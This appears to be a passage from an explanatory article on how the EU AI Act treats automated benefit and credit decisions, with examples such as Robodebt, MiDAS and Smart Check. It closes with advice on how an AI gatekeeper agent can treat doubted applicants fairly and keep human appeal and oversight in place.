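The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. They include systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. They also include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score.

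Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before using such a system for these purposes. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

The Act's entry on credit exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The high-risk duties apply if a lender's software rates the trader a poor credit risk, but they may not apply if it flags her stated income as fraudulent, even though she loses the loan either way. The Act's introduction seems to describe a narrower exemption, for fraud detection that EU law provides for, so courts may have to decide how broad the exemption is.

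The entry on benefits contains no such exception. The Act does exempt some preparatory tools, but not those that profile people, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about them. Smart Check profiled people, so the exemption wouldn't have applied even if Amsterdam had argued that the tool only prepared work for human investigators.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS at all, even though simple programs can do as much harm as sophisticated ones. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introduction excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt followed such a rule when it divided a year's pay by 26. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

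The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on older laws, such as the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that this restriction can cover a credit score if lenders rely on it heavily.

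### What a gatekeeper owes an applicant it doubts

Most of the people an agent flags may be honest, so it should treat a doubted applicant in a way that would be fair if she were telling the truth. It can start by asking everyone in the same position the same questions, in a language they understand well. If two records conflict, the agent can ask a follow-up question, as long as it asks everyone whose records conflict in that way. A nervous tone or poor spelling isn't a reason to ask more.

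The operator can test this by sending its agent pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name, a dialect or the applicant's education. If one version regularly gets more questions or refusals, the agent isn't ready to use. Checking a random sample of real refusals would then show whether the agent still wrongly refuses honest people from some groups, including for reasons the invented pairs don't cover.

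When an applicant's details don't match, the agent should tell her which ones without accusing her of lying. If she doesn't reply, the agency should try a letter or a phone call. It may eventually have to close her application, but it shouldn't record her silence as an admission of fraud.

Someone who lacks the usual document needs another way to prove the same thing, such as a neighbour's statement for the claimant. The agency should collect any evidence it can get more easily than she can. In Robodebt, for example, officials could have asked employers for the fortnightly wages instead of leaving recipients to find old payslips. The patient can't document his pain, so the agent should get him examined promptly.

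Finally, she needs to be able to appeal to a person who can overrule the agent and isn't bound by the same decision tree. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions they heard, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency noted that hearings often brought out new facts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how any automated system works, and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It also said an agency should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this.

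If the reviewer clears her, the agency should pay what it owes and correct its records, including the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent may treat the old flag as a reason to doubt her the next time she applies.
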